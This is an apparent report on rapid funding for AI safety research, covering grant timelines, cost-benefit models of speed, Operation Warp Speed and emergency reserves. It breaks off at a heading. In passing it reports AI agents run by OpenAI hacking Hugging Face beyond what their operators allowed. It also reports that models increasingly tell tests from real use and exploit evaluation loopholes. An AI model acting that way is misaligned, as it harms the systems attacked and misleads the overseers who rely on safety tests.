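# Rapid funding for AI safety research when evidence of risk suddenly changes

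## What rapid funding is and why ordinary grants are slow

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research, its best-known branch, aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Companies do some of this work in-house. Universities, non-profit laboratories and independent researchers do much of the rest and depend on grants. A rapid funding mechanism is an arrangement made in advance that lets a funder award and pay grants in days or weeks instead of months. Science agencies and relief organisations already use such mechanisms for epidemics and disasters.

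The argument for a rapid fund in AI safety is that research questions can become urgent faster than ordinary grants can be made. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Within days, the attack had raised urgent new research questions about how the agents had coordinated and whether others could do the same. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, which already had funding. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given Redwood $36 million eight months before the breach.

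A team without rapid funding would have had to wait for an ordinary grant. Review of a typical US federal science grant takes 9 to 12 months, according to *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), an essay from the think tank IFP comparing the National Science Foundation (NSF) with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A researcher who applied in July 2026 for money to study the Hugging Face breach could expect an answer between April and July 2027.

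### The stages of an ordinary grant

An ordinary grant passes through six stages: call design, application, review, approval, contract and payment. Three funders publish enough of their timetables to show how the time is spent. NSF charts its process from the announcement of a funding opportunity to the award. NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, does something similar in *Timelines & Due Dates* and *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched a £15 million alignment fund on 30 July 2025 and sets out its dates in *The Alignment Project*.

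| | NSF | NIAID | Alignment Project (as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 90 days | outside the count | 6 weeks, then 4 more for shortlisted teams |
| Review and approval | 6 months | about 7 months | 1 week, then 3 to 5 more |
| Contract and award | 30 days | roughly 1 to 13 months | no stated length |
| Total | about 10 months | 8 to 20 months from the due date | 14 to 16 weeks to a decision |

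The table omits call design, the stage when the funder decides what research it wants, who may apply and how it will judge them, and then writes this up as a public invitation. Nobody can apply until this stage ends, but official timelines leave it out because they start when the invitation goes out.

Applicants then need time to write. NSF's ninety days is generous, but a proposal has to include a research plan, a budget and usually the consent of a host university. The UK institute first asked applicants for a short expression of interest. Only those it shortlisted wrote a full proposal, over four weeks and with help from a member of its staff. This spares the others a lot of wasted effort, but it adds a stage to the process.

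Review is the longest stage at the American agencies. NIH relies mainly on external peer review, in which experts from outside the agency assess applications, and those experts meet four or five months after the due date. IFP attributes the delay mostly to logistics. The reviewers are academics with other jobs who correspond by email across time zones for little or no pay, so the agency cannot easily hurry them and must wait for the slowest. NIH also runs only three review cycles a year, so an applicant who just misses one deadline waits about four months for the next. NSF has two small programmes that use internal review by its own staff, and these usually get money to researchers in under a month. The long wait therefore results from a choice about how to review, though Congress made much of that choice for NIH by requiring peer review for most of its funding decisions.

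A grant is approved when someone with authority to spend the money agrees to fund it. The decision may take an afternoon, but the people who make it often meet on fixed dates. At NIH, most applications go to an advisory council about seven months after the due date, two or three months after peer review. At NSF, a division director has to agree with the programme officer's recommendation to fund a project.

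At the contract stage, NSF's grants office checks the applicant's business and finances and the policy implications of the award, and it can still turn down a proposal that the scientific staff have recommended. At NIAID, the final stage can end about a month after the council meeting or take more than a year. The institute tells applicants that the timing of its annual budget from Congress affects when it can make awards, and reforming peer review would not change that.

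Payment can add a delay even after everyone has signed the grant agreement. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), grantees receive their money monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and the institute considers advances only in exceptional circumstances. A large university can cover the first month's salaries and computing bills from its own funds, but a small new group may not be able to. Funders often want to reach new groups when evidence of risk suddenly changes.

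Decisions can also take longer than planned. The institute expected to give applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, but it announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement came about 29 weeks after launch, roughly double the planned time, though successful applicants may have heard privately before then. One plausible reason is high demand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 for full proposals, from which expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The institute advertises a shorter process for smaller grants of up to £200,000. The stages listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* add up to at most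 about ten weeks from first submission to decision.

### Funding delay

These timetables measure the process as an applicant meets it. A funder who wants to respond to an event needs a longer measure, one that starts with the event. The funding delay is the time from the event that changes the evidence to the day a research team can spend the money. It is a sum:

*funding delay = noticing + call design + application + review + approval + contract + payment + starting work*

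"Starting work" belongs in the sum because a team with money but no staff, computing power or access to the relevant AI model cannot yet spend it on research.

AI news travels in hours, but a funder must also conclude that the news changes what it should pay for, and this can take a long time even for a specialist. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, conceded that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were raising the value of technical safety work, and that it was "now playing catch-up". There can be good reasons to be slow. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A funder deciding whether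 one alarming result justifies a new programme faces much the same problem.

Suppose a funder takes two weeks to decide that an event matters, four weeks to write a call, and 29 weeks to get from launch to awards, as the Alignment Project did. The winners then need four more weeks to sign contracts and begin. The figures other than the 29 weeks are made up, but modest. The funding delay is 39 weeks, or nine months, and an official timeline would normally leave out ten of those weeks.

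The best way to save time depends on the funder. At NSF, review takes six of the ten months, so judging proposals faster would help a great deal. In the Alignment Project's original plan, writing proposals took ten of the 14 to 16 weeks and assessment took four to six. Even with instant review, a funder that copied that plan would still need ten weeks, so it would do better to ask for shorter proposals.

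Private foundations can drop whole stages of the grant process because no legislature tells them how to review proposals. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation about it. Those 12 days exclude the time taken to notice the need beforehand and to arrange the contract, payment and hiring afterward.

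Once formal steps are removed, the limit is staff time, and having money available does little to shorten the delay if nobody is free to decide where it should go. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually sit in an account. A recruitment post has good reason to emphasize the shortage, but the foundation's own account agrees with it.

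### Three kinds of change in evidence

What a funder should support quickly depends on whether the change is a capability surprise, an AI incident, or the failure of a safety method that people relied on.

A capability surprise is a finding that an AI system can do something important much earlier or better than funders had assumed. Coefficient Giving's 2025 article gives an example from biology. In a survey, domain experts and skilled forecasters estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Within months, leading models had reached some of those capabilities. After a finding like this, people other than the developer urgently need to test how far the ability extends and whether it helps novices or only experts who hardly needed help. Defence comes next, and sometimes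 it has to start before the tests finish. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as able to find and exploit security holes faster and more reliably than most human specialists. Somebody had to start closing those holes without waiting for further tests.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators allowed, as in the Hugging Face breach. Investigators need to establish what the system did, in what order, why its safeguards did not stop it, and whether it could happen again. The evidence is usually in the records of the companies involved. A grant can pay investigators, but it cannot oblige a company to give them access. After the breach, OpenAI brought in the outside analysts. Once investigators have an account of events, other teams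 may want to reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions, which again takes money and computing power.

The failure of a safety method is less visible than either, and arguably worse. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and governments and the public rely on the results. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a method like this stops working, every earlier reassurance based on it is also in some doubt. The first thing to fund is replication, to learn whether the failure appears in other models and other versions of the test. Researchers then need to repair the method or find a substitute, which will probably take longer than any emergency grant lasts. The method may also fail gradually, with results that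 look worse and worse, which would make noticing the failure the hardest step.

Events do not always fit one label. The Hugging Face breach was an incident, but it also gave new evidence of what a group of agents can do together over several days. Sorting events is still useful because the type determines whom a funder should contact: people with access to the model, people who can read a company's logs, or people who know the method that failed.

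### Who pays for AI safety research in late 2026

Foundations and individual donors supply most of the grant money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, estimates that Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, will give about $1 billion this year. It also estimates $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; and about $100 million each from the foundations Macroscopic and Astralis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute about $64 million from its main round, nearly all of it from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. With smaller funders included, the bulletin's estimates for 2026 total roughly $1.85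 billion. This total is uncertain because some money appears twice as it passes from one funder to another, many entries are best guesses, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants. Funding has nonetheless grown. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026 alone, compared with $351 million in all of 2025. It also accounts for more than half of the 2026 estimate, so how quickly the field gets funded depends largely on how quickly Coefficient Giving makes grants.

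Companies and governments give less in grants, though companies also pay for safety research by their own staff. The chip maker Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, which grew to £27 million with help from other partners. The British government's research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now thinks it is unlikely to run anything like it again in 2026. In the United States, FedScoop reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, received $10 million in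 fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. That was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, NIST, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) outlines a plan to raise the centre's budget to $28 million. On these figures, a rapid funding mechanism for AI safety would have to draw mainly on private money, at least for now.

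Speed brings two risks. A funder that decides in days may pay for weak, duplicate or even harmful work because nobody had time to look closely. Its decisions may also be captured, meaning steered towards the interests of a donor, company, faction or circle of acquaintances. Capture is a real concern in AI safety because, as Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

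## Working out how much speed is worth

Funders who decide quickly may fund weaker work, but if they decide slowly, the results may arrive after the people who needed them have already acted. Funders can weigh both risks in a short calculation to decide whether a case deserves the fast route.

### Delay against quality

Take a project that would be worth 1 if a well-chosen team could start it on the day of the event. Each week of delay removes a fraction *r* of that starting value. Hurried selection removes a fraction *q* of whatever is left, since the funder ends up with a worse project than a slower process would have found. So:

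*value by the ordinary route = 1 − r × ordinary delay in weeks*

*value by the fast route = (1 − q) × (1 − r × fast delay in weeks)*

Suppose the ordinary route takes 36 weeks, a little less than the 39 in the earlier example. The fast route takes four weeks, and hurried selection costs 20% of the value. If the project loses 1% of its starting value a week, the ordinary route delivers 0.64 and the fast route about 0.77. If it loses only 0.3% a week, the ordinary route delivers 0.89 and the fast route 0.79. The two routes tie when

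*r = q ÷ (ordinary delay − (1 − q) × fast delay) = 0.2 ÷ 32.8*

or about 0.6% a week. (If each week removes a fraction of what remains, and not of the starting value, the tie comes at 0.7%.)

A project losing 0.6% a week declines slowly. It takes about 82 weeks, or just over a year and a half, to lose half its value. A funder with a 36-week process should therefore use the fast route for any project that would lose half its value in less than 82 weeks, even if moving quickly wastes a fifth of the value.

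The answer depends heavily on how slow the ordinary route is. The table gives the weekly loss at which a four-week fast route and each of two ordinary routes are equally good. Ten weeks is roughly what the UK AI Security Institute advertises for its smaller grants.

| Value lost through hurried selection (*q*) | Tie against a 36-week process | Tie against a 10-week process |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% a week | 0.8% a week |
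| 10% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

A funder that already decides in ten weeks gains little from an emergency route unless the work would lose half its value within about four months.

Funding staff won't know *r* for a given project, but they can usually estimate when its result would be worth half as much. For example, a study might test whether a newly released model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. If half of the study's value comes from what it shows about that model, and the developer will replace the model in six months, the study loses half its value in 26 weeks, or 1.9% a week. At that rate, the fast route is better than a 36-week process unless hurried selection loses two-thirds of the value.

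The other number, *q*, is harder to estimate. IFP saw no clear sign that NSF's quick pandemic grants funded worse research, though it notes that a few successes cannot settle whether they did. A cautious funder can run the calculation with *q* at 50% and see whether the fast route is still better.

The calculation also leaves out staff time. Every case on the fast route takes a grantmaker away from other work, and grantmakers are scarce in AI safety. If too many cases qualify, they will queue, and the fast route will take ten or twelve weeks instead of four. A funder should probably reserve it for cases well above the break-even point.

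### Deadlines, and work that can wait

People need some research by a particular date. A company may want an outside test before it releases a model, or a regulator may take evidence only until a rule becomes final. Such research keeps nearly all its value until that date and then loses most of it at once, so a steady weekly loss describes it poorly.

When there is a deadline, the funder should compare it with the date each route would finish. If the research itself takes 12 weeks, a project on the fast route finishes in week 16 and one on the ordinary route in week 48. If the deadline falls between those weeks, the funder should use the fast route, however rough the selection, provided the project is still worth doing. If the deadline falls after week 48, the ordinary route is better because it leads to better projects and still finishes in time. If the deadline falls before week 16, a new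 grant will come too late by either route, and the funder's best hope is a team that has already started.

Late results often keep some value. For example, an outside test of a model already on sale can still prompt the developer to fix it. With *q* at 20%, the ordinary route is better if late results would keep more than 80% of their value.

Companies also rarely announce release dates far ahead, and the dates move, so the funder has to estimate probabilities. Leaving aside deadlines too early for either route, the fast route is better when the chance that the deadline falls between the two finishing dates is greater than *q*. If *q* is 20%, a chance slightly above one in five is enough.

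Some work is just as useful if it starts a year later, so fast funding has no advantage. Theoretical research on what it means for an AI system to share human goals is a likely example, as is a training programme for doctoral students. An alarming event may make such work look more important, and a funder may rightly spend more on it afterwards, but the funder can still take time to select projects carefully. IFP notes that in normal years the returns to science funding barely change from month to month. A few projects benefit from waiting. A study of an AI incident will be better once the company has handed over its logs, so paying a team to start before then may achieve very little.

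### Operation Warp Speed as a purchase of time

The trade-offs so far have only involved giving up quality for speed. A funder can also spend more money to move faster, by paying for a later step before it knows whether an earlier one has worked. The United States did this on a very large scale in 2020.

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defence departments, announced on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how companies saved time. They began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running, and in some cases the government took on the financial risk that a trial would fail and leave the doses unusable. Companies also overlapped the phases of their trials. One told GAO that it spent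 three weeks reviewing mid-stage data before starting its final trial, when it might normally spend six months.

The companies saved much of the time by waiting less between steps, though they also ran some animal studies alongside human trials or relied on data from related vaccines. All six still gathered safety and antibody data from small groups of people before they began large trials. The two vaccines that regulators authorised in December 2020 showed about 95% efficacy in trials. The government risked losing money on vaccines that failed, but a vaccine still had to pass a trial before it reached the public.

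The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) puts the total at at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The early awards mostly paid for development, and those from July 2020 mostly paid for manufacturing or doses. The money went mainly to six vaccines built on three different technologies, because officials could not know which would succeed.

Estimates of what the time was worth are much larger. According to the White House's *Operation Warp Speed Delivers Best Early Vaccination Rate of the G20*, the president's economic advisers calculated in summer 2020 that getting vaccines out one month sooner would be worth $155 billion, though this was the government's advance estimate of its own programme's value. *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19* (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025) compares the year from April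 2021 with the second half of 2020. US output was $933.1 billion higher, or about $78 billion a month, and the paper values the lives saved at a further $371.6 billion. It attributes the whole rise in output to vaccines and treatments, although some recovery would surely have happened anyway. Its health figure may be too low, since it counts about 100,000 lives saved, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 235,000 over a shorter period.

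Even so, the programme needed to save only a little time to cover its cost. At $155 billion a month, a $20 billion programme pays for itself by saving four days. At $78 billion a month, it needs to save eight days. If vaccines and treatments caused only a fifth of the rise in output, it needs to save less than six weeks. Nobody can say exactly how much time the programme saved, because the companies had already worked on the same technologies for years. But the US health department thought that overlapping the trial phases could by itself save months.

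By some estimates, governments should have spent far more to get COVID-19 vaccines sooner. The Mercatus Center's *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, a talk by one of the economists who advised the White House, gives the group's original recommendation of about $150 billion in worldwide spending on some 18 vaccines. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) modelled a world in which vaccines had arrived within 100 days, in April 2020. According to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, this could have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The review *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* values this at about $14 trillion. CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccine development, commissioned the modelling and has an interest in a large estimate. The calculation also assumes that a vaccine could have been ready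 so soon.

More money stopped speeding up COVID-19 vaccine production once manufacturers ran short of supplies. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had contracted to supply by the end of March. Representatives of one vaccine factory told GAO that they had waited four to twelve weeks for items that, before the pandemic, suppliers could typically ship within a week. In AI safety, the equivalent shortages would probably be of computing power, experienced researchers and access to models.

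A research funder can make the same kind of purchase on a small scale. Suppose the second stage of a study needs $300,000 of computing power, and reserving it before the first stage's results are in would save six weeks. If the first stage has an even chance of failing, the funder loses $300,000 half the time and gains six weeks the other half, which averages out to $50,000 per week gained. By the earlier calculation, a week is worth that much for a project that starts out worth $5 million and loses 1% of that value each week.

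The $5 million is the weak point in this calculation. Economists could put a dollar value on a month of the pandemic because they could count deaths and lost output, but nobody has a comparable figure for learning a month earlier how a group of AI agents coordinated an attack. For AI safety, the calculation is therefore more useful for ruling out bad purchases than for justifying large ones.

### The best project and the harmful one

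The loss from hurried selection may matter less than the simple model implies. IFP argues that a science funder's success in a crisis depends much more on its biggest wins than on the average quality of its projects. During the pandemic, the mRNA vaccine did more good than anything else, while the average COVID-19 project may have done almost none. External peer review slows down every project to keep out the weak ones, and that delay is hard to justify if the weak ones hardly affect the outcome. IFP would rather have agencies "take more shots on goal" by funding more projects.

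An example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a funder makes ten grants after careful review, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 65%. If hurried selection cuts each grant's chance to 8%, ten grants give a 57% chance, but thirteen give 66%. If one breakthrough is all that matters, three extra grants make up for the worse judgement, and the funder gets results months earlier. This assumes that thirteen capable teams exist, and in a small field they may be harder to find than the money.

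It also assumes that a failed grant wastes only money. This was roughly true of most pandemic laboratory research, though badly designed trials could also use up patients whom better trials needed. Some AI safety grants could do damage. A study of how rogue agents coordinate might include instructions that others could use. An unreliable safety test might persuade a company that a dangerous model was fit to release. Work meant to make models safer may also make them more capable.

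Suppose, then, that each hurried grant has a 1% chance of doing as much harm as a breakthrough does good, and that careful review cuts this to 0.2%. The chance of at least one harmful grant is about 12% for the thirteen hurried grants and 2% for the ten careful ones. Before counting delay, careful review now has the higher net score, 63 against 54. But with the same 36-week and four-week routes, the hurried programme comes out ahead if the work loses more than about 0.4% of its value a week.

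The size of the harm matters much more. If a bad grant does ten times as much damage as a breakthrough does good, the hurried programme does more harm than good on average, however quickly the work loses value. Making more grants cannot fix this, because each one adds another chance of damage.

The best-project argument is therefore a good reason to rank proposals less strictly by merit, but not to stop asking what could go wrong. Ranking hundreds of proposals takes a panel, while a specialist may need only a day or two to decide whether one proposal would produce something dangerous. The vaccine companies similarly shortened their waits but still collected safety data before the large trials.

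### The case for a fixed rule

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that a funder might do nearly as well by choosing a sensible level of safety spending and keeping to it, without the trouble of making emergency decisions in response to events. The most explicit support for this view comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which uses an economic model to study how an AI company should divide its chips between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers.

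The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Danger grows as AI improves, but safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. Gan starts from a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI if the company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. That figure is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range that goes down to 25%. A regulator then chooses the split of computing power that makes catastrophe least likely, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed.

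The regulator must choose a split before knowing how well safety research works. Gan sets out 13 possible cases. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as expected. In others, half of what researchers learn no longer protects against the strongest models, or the danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator keeps the same split in every case, and Gan compares the result with the best constant split a fully informed regulator would have picked.

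In ten of the 13 cases, the uninformed choice adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This is because a split causes the same lost service and delay however productive safety research turns out to be. The regulator therefore knows from the start which splits are acceptable, and similar ones turn out best each time.

In the other three cases, safety research also speeds up capability research, which Gan calls capability spillover. The worst loss in these cases is about 5 to 8 points, depending on the limits. A fixed split has to be feasible in every case, so it gives safety only a modest share. A regulator who knew about the spillover would see that safety work was hurting customers less than expected and would do more of it. Spillover seems likely in practice, since training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

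Even without spillover, the result is limited evidence about the value of reacting to events. Gan compares one constant split with another, so the 0.28 points measure the loss from not knowing something at the start, and nobody changes course when news arrives. Elsewhere, Gan does let the split change over time. The best constant split that takes computing power only from customers leaves a 58% risk of catastrophe, while a schedule that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then tapers off leaves 51%. Starting high helps because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less when the computing power is taken early. But the regulator plans this schedule in advance, so the comparison is evidence for spending early rather than for responding quickly.

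Gan also keeps the underlying danger the same in all 13 cases, which is the assumption a capability surprise would break. In a separate test, Gan varies the danger and treats the productivity of safety research as known. The level of risk then changes a good deal, but who should give up computing power hardly changes. This is mildly encouraging for fixed rules, though it does not test a rule chosen before the danger changed.

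The model better fits the failure of a safety method, because a failed method makes safety research less productive than people believed. Gan includes that case. When productivity alone falls to half or a quarter of what the regulator expected, the fixed split loses less than 0.1 points. So on this model, a funder that learns a widely used safety test no longer works has little reason to change its total spending on safety.

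A funder that sets its total budget by a fixed rule would still need to change what it spends the money on. The model doesn't distinguish between kinds of safety research, so it can't be used to make that choice. After the Hugging Face breach, the urgent need was for work on how agents coordinate, and a funder could have met it without raising its total budget. A fixed rule may therefore be a reasonable way to set the total, as long as staff can redirect part of it within weeks.

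## Setting money aside before it is needed

Staff can redirect money within weeks only if someone has decided beforehand which money they may use. The most direct way to do this is a standing reserve, which a funder sets aside before any emergency, with rules for when staff may spend it and how to refill it. Relief and health agencies have run such reserves for decades. Most have learned to pay quickly but have found it much harder to keep enough money in the fund.

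### Four emergency funds

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is the UN's main reserve for humanitarian crises. According to CERF, the UN General Assembly created it in 1991 as a $50 million pool for loans to UN agencies and added a $450 million grant element in December 2005. The fund has one funding window for new or worsening emergencies and another for crises that donors have neglected (CERF, 2025). For the first window, CERF looks for a direct link between each activity and a "trigger", such as a new crisis (CERF, 2020). The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approves the money, and only UN agencies can receive it, according to *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026), a briefing from InterAction, an alliance of aid charities.

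The World Health Organization (WHO) has had a Contingency Fund for Emergencies since 2015, the year after Ebola spread through West Africa. WHO's *Allocations* says the fund covers the gap before money from other sources arrives. Luxtoday's *Luxembourg is to contribute 150000 euros to the WHO fund* puts its target at $100 million, all from voluntary contributions. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* lists releases of $500,000 on 15 May 2026 and $3.4 million on 19 May for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first release came two days before WHO announced a global emergency.

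The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs the Disaster Response Emergency Fund, which pays national societies such as the Kenya Red Cross. According to IFRC (2026), the fund supported 170 operations in 2025, with an average grant of 352,733 Swiss francs. Under rules that took effect that June, staff check a request's eligibility and compliance within 24 hours of it reaching Geneva. They can then release a quarter of the money before the full review ends.

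The fourth fund is the US Public Health Emergency Fund, which Congress created in 1983. The release rule is simple, since the health secretary may spend the money after declaring a public health emergency. But Congress has put almost nothing into the fund for decades, and it held about $57,000 when the Zika virus threatened the United States in 2016.

CERF's *Facts and Figures* (2025) and WHO's *Contingency fund for emergencies* (2026) supply most of the remaining figures in the table.

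| | UN (CERF) | WHO | Red Cross | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Target $1 billion a year; about $400 million income in 2025 | Target $100 million; nearly $30 million paid out in 2025 | Target CHF 100 million a year; CHF 77.4 million allocated in 2025 | About $57,000 in 2016 |
| Release rule | One official approves, for a new, worsening or neglected crisis | WHO approves an emergency request | Eligibility check, then full review | Health secretary declares an emergency |
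| Speed | Work starts within 48 hours of a request, on average | Often 24 hours or less | 10.6 days from trigger to approval, on average | Immediate, if there were money |
| Refill | Donors' yearly pledges | Voluntary gifts and unspent money | Gifts, unspent money and insurance | A vote in Congress |

The speeds are not comparable because they are measured from different starting points. CERF and WHO count from the request, while the Red Cross figure of 10.6 days counts from the event. Approval takes only 4.9 days once a request has arrived, so more than half of the wait passes before anyone asks for the money. In the Middle East and North Africa, the gap between disaster and approval averaged 14 days, which IFRC attributes partly to assessments and internal clearances in the country concerned. After approval, signing a project agreement took another 14 days on average. An AI safety reserve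 that promised a decision in two days could have similar delays before the request and after the decision.

The Red Cross fund has also stopped lending for all but the largest emergencies. It used to lend start-up money to big appeals, which were supposed to repay once donations reached twice the loan. Few did, and since June 2025 most of this money has gone out as grants. CERF, too, started with loans and added grants later. An AI safety fund could reasonably lend to a team whose ordinary grant is on its way if that grant is nearly certain, since the repayment would refill the reserve. Otherwise, the fund will probably lose the money as it would with a grant, but find out later.

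### Cash, pledges and permission to redirect

Cash is the fastest form of reserve and the easiest to understand, but until an emergency comes, the money only earns interest.

A callable pledge is a donor's signed promise to pay when the funder asks. The donor keeps the money invested in the meantime, and several donors can share the cost of one emergency, but the funder depends on each of them being able and willing to pay when asked. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) makes a similar promise to the agencies it supports, and pays when the conditions written into a plan are met. By May 2026 it had committed $133.2 million to 24 plans for climate shocks in 20 countries, according to its *Climate Action Account* (2026). In Bangladesh in 2024, the money went out 16 minutes after flood warnings and reached communities five days before the flood peaked.

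Insurance is like a callable pledge that the fund pays for. IFRC insured its emergency fund against extreme years with a policy that pays according to how much the fund has allocated, as Centre for Disaster Protection's *Beyond parametric* explains. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, by contrast, paid out according to outbreak statistics. In 2024, floods, typhoons and wildfires pushed the fund's costs past CHF 33 million and triggered a payout. Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Disaster Risk Financing* puts the payout at CHF 7 million, while Climate Centre's *IFRC emergency fund's 'pivotal year' driven by intensifying climate and complex emergencies* (2025) reports CHF 14.4 million from the policy that year. IFRC spent CHF 3.4 million on insurance in 2025. Reinsurers currently cover only natural hazards, and IFRC could not add epidemics to the next policy. If insurers won't cover epidemics,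 which have a long history, they are unlikely to offer good terms for AI incidents.

When staff have permission to redirect money from an existing budget, no money sits idle, but some other work loses funding. In February 2016 the White House asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika. In April, officials moved $589 million from other accounts, most of it left over from the Ebola response. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September. Without permission to redirect money, the Zika response would have had very little new money for more than seven months.

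Redirecting money can be quick if staff also have a faster procedure for spending it. The UN's country funds make ordinary and emergency grants from the same pool. InterAction reports that ordinary grants take 5 to 12 weeks from strategy to payment, while emergency grants take 8 to 20 days from the trigger. The same official approves both, and recipients meet the same vetting standards. The emergency route is faster because it uses shorter paperwork and invites selected organisations to apply instead of issuing an open call.

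For AI safety, the best way to set money aside depends on the funder. Coefficient Giving, which may give about $1 billion this year, could find $30 million for an emergency by redirecting 3% of its budget. A fund with $5 million a year has usually promised most of it already and would need a cash reserve. A group of donors who don't want to hand over money in advance could sign callable pledges, preferably with a small cash pool to fund the first grants while the pledges come in.

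### How large a reserve

The size depends on how often shocks come, how much each one costs and how often somebody refills the reserve. Suppose there are two shocks a year on average, each needs $10 million, and the funder restores the reserve to full size every January. If shocks arrive independently of one another, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *n* shocks is

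*P(n) = e⁻² × 2ⁿ ÷ n!*

The chances of zero, one, two and three shocks in a year are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1% and 18.0%. These add up to 85.7%, so a $30 million reserve, which covers three shocks, runs short in the remaining 14.3% of years.

| Reserve | Chance of running short in a year | Average unmet need a year | Average left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 32% | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
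| $30 million | 14% | $2.2 million | $12.2 million |
| $40 million | 5% | $0.8 million | $20.8 million |
| $50 million | 2% | $0.2 million | $30.2 million |

A reserve that exactly matches average need is too small in nearly one year in three. Raising the reserve from $20 million to $30 million pays for an extra $3.2 million of urgent work in an average year, while raising it from $40 million to $50 million pays for only about $500,000 more. With these numbers, $30 million or $40 million looks sensible, and a funder with permission to redirect money could accept the smaller amount.

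Real shocks may cluster, because one powerful model can cause a capability surprise in spring and several incidents by autumn. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with an average of one shock, and half are busy, with an average of three. The average across all years is still two, but a $30 million reserve now runs short in 19% of years and a $40 million reserve in 9%.

The cost per shock is a guess. It happens to equal the initial sum that Coefficient Giving approved for its mathematics institute, but a small replication study might need $300,000. If shocks cost half the assumed amount, the funder can halve the reserve.

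Refilling the reserve matters as much as its starting size. Without refills, a $40 million reserve covers four shocks and lasts about two years on average. Real funds are not guaranteed a full refill every January. The Red Cross fund ended 2025 with CHF 30.1 million, less than five months of allocations at that year's rate.

### Spending now or holding back

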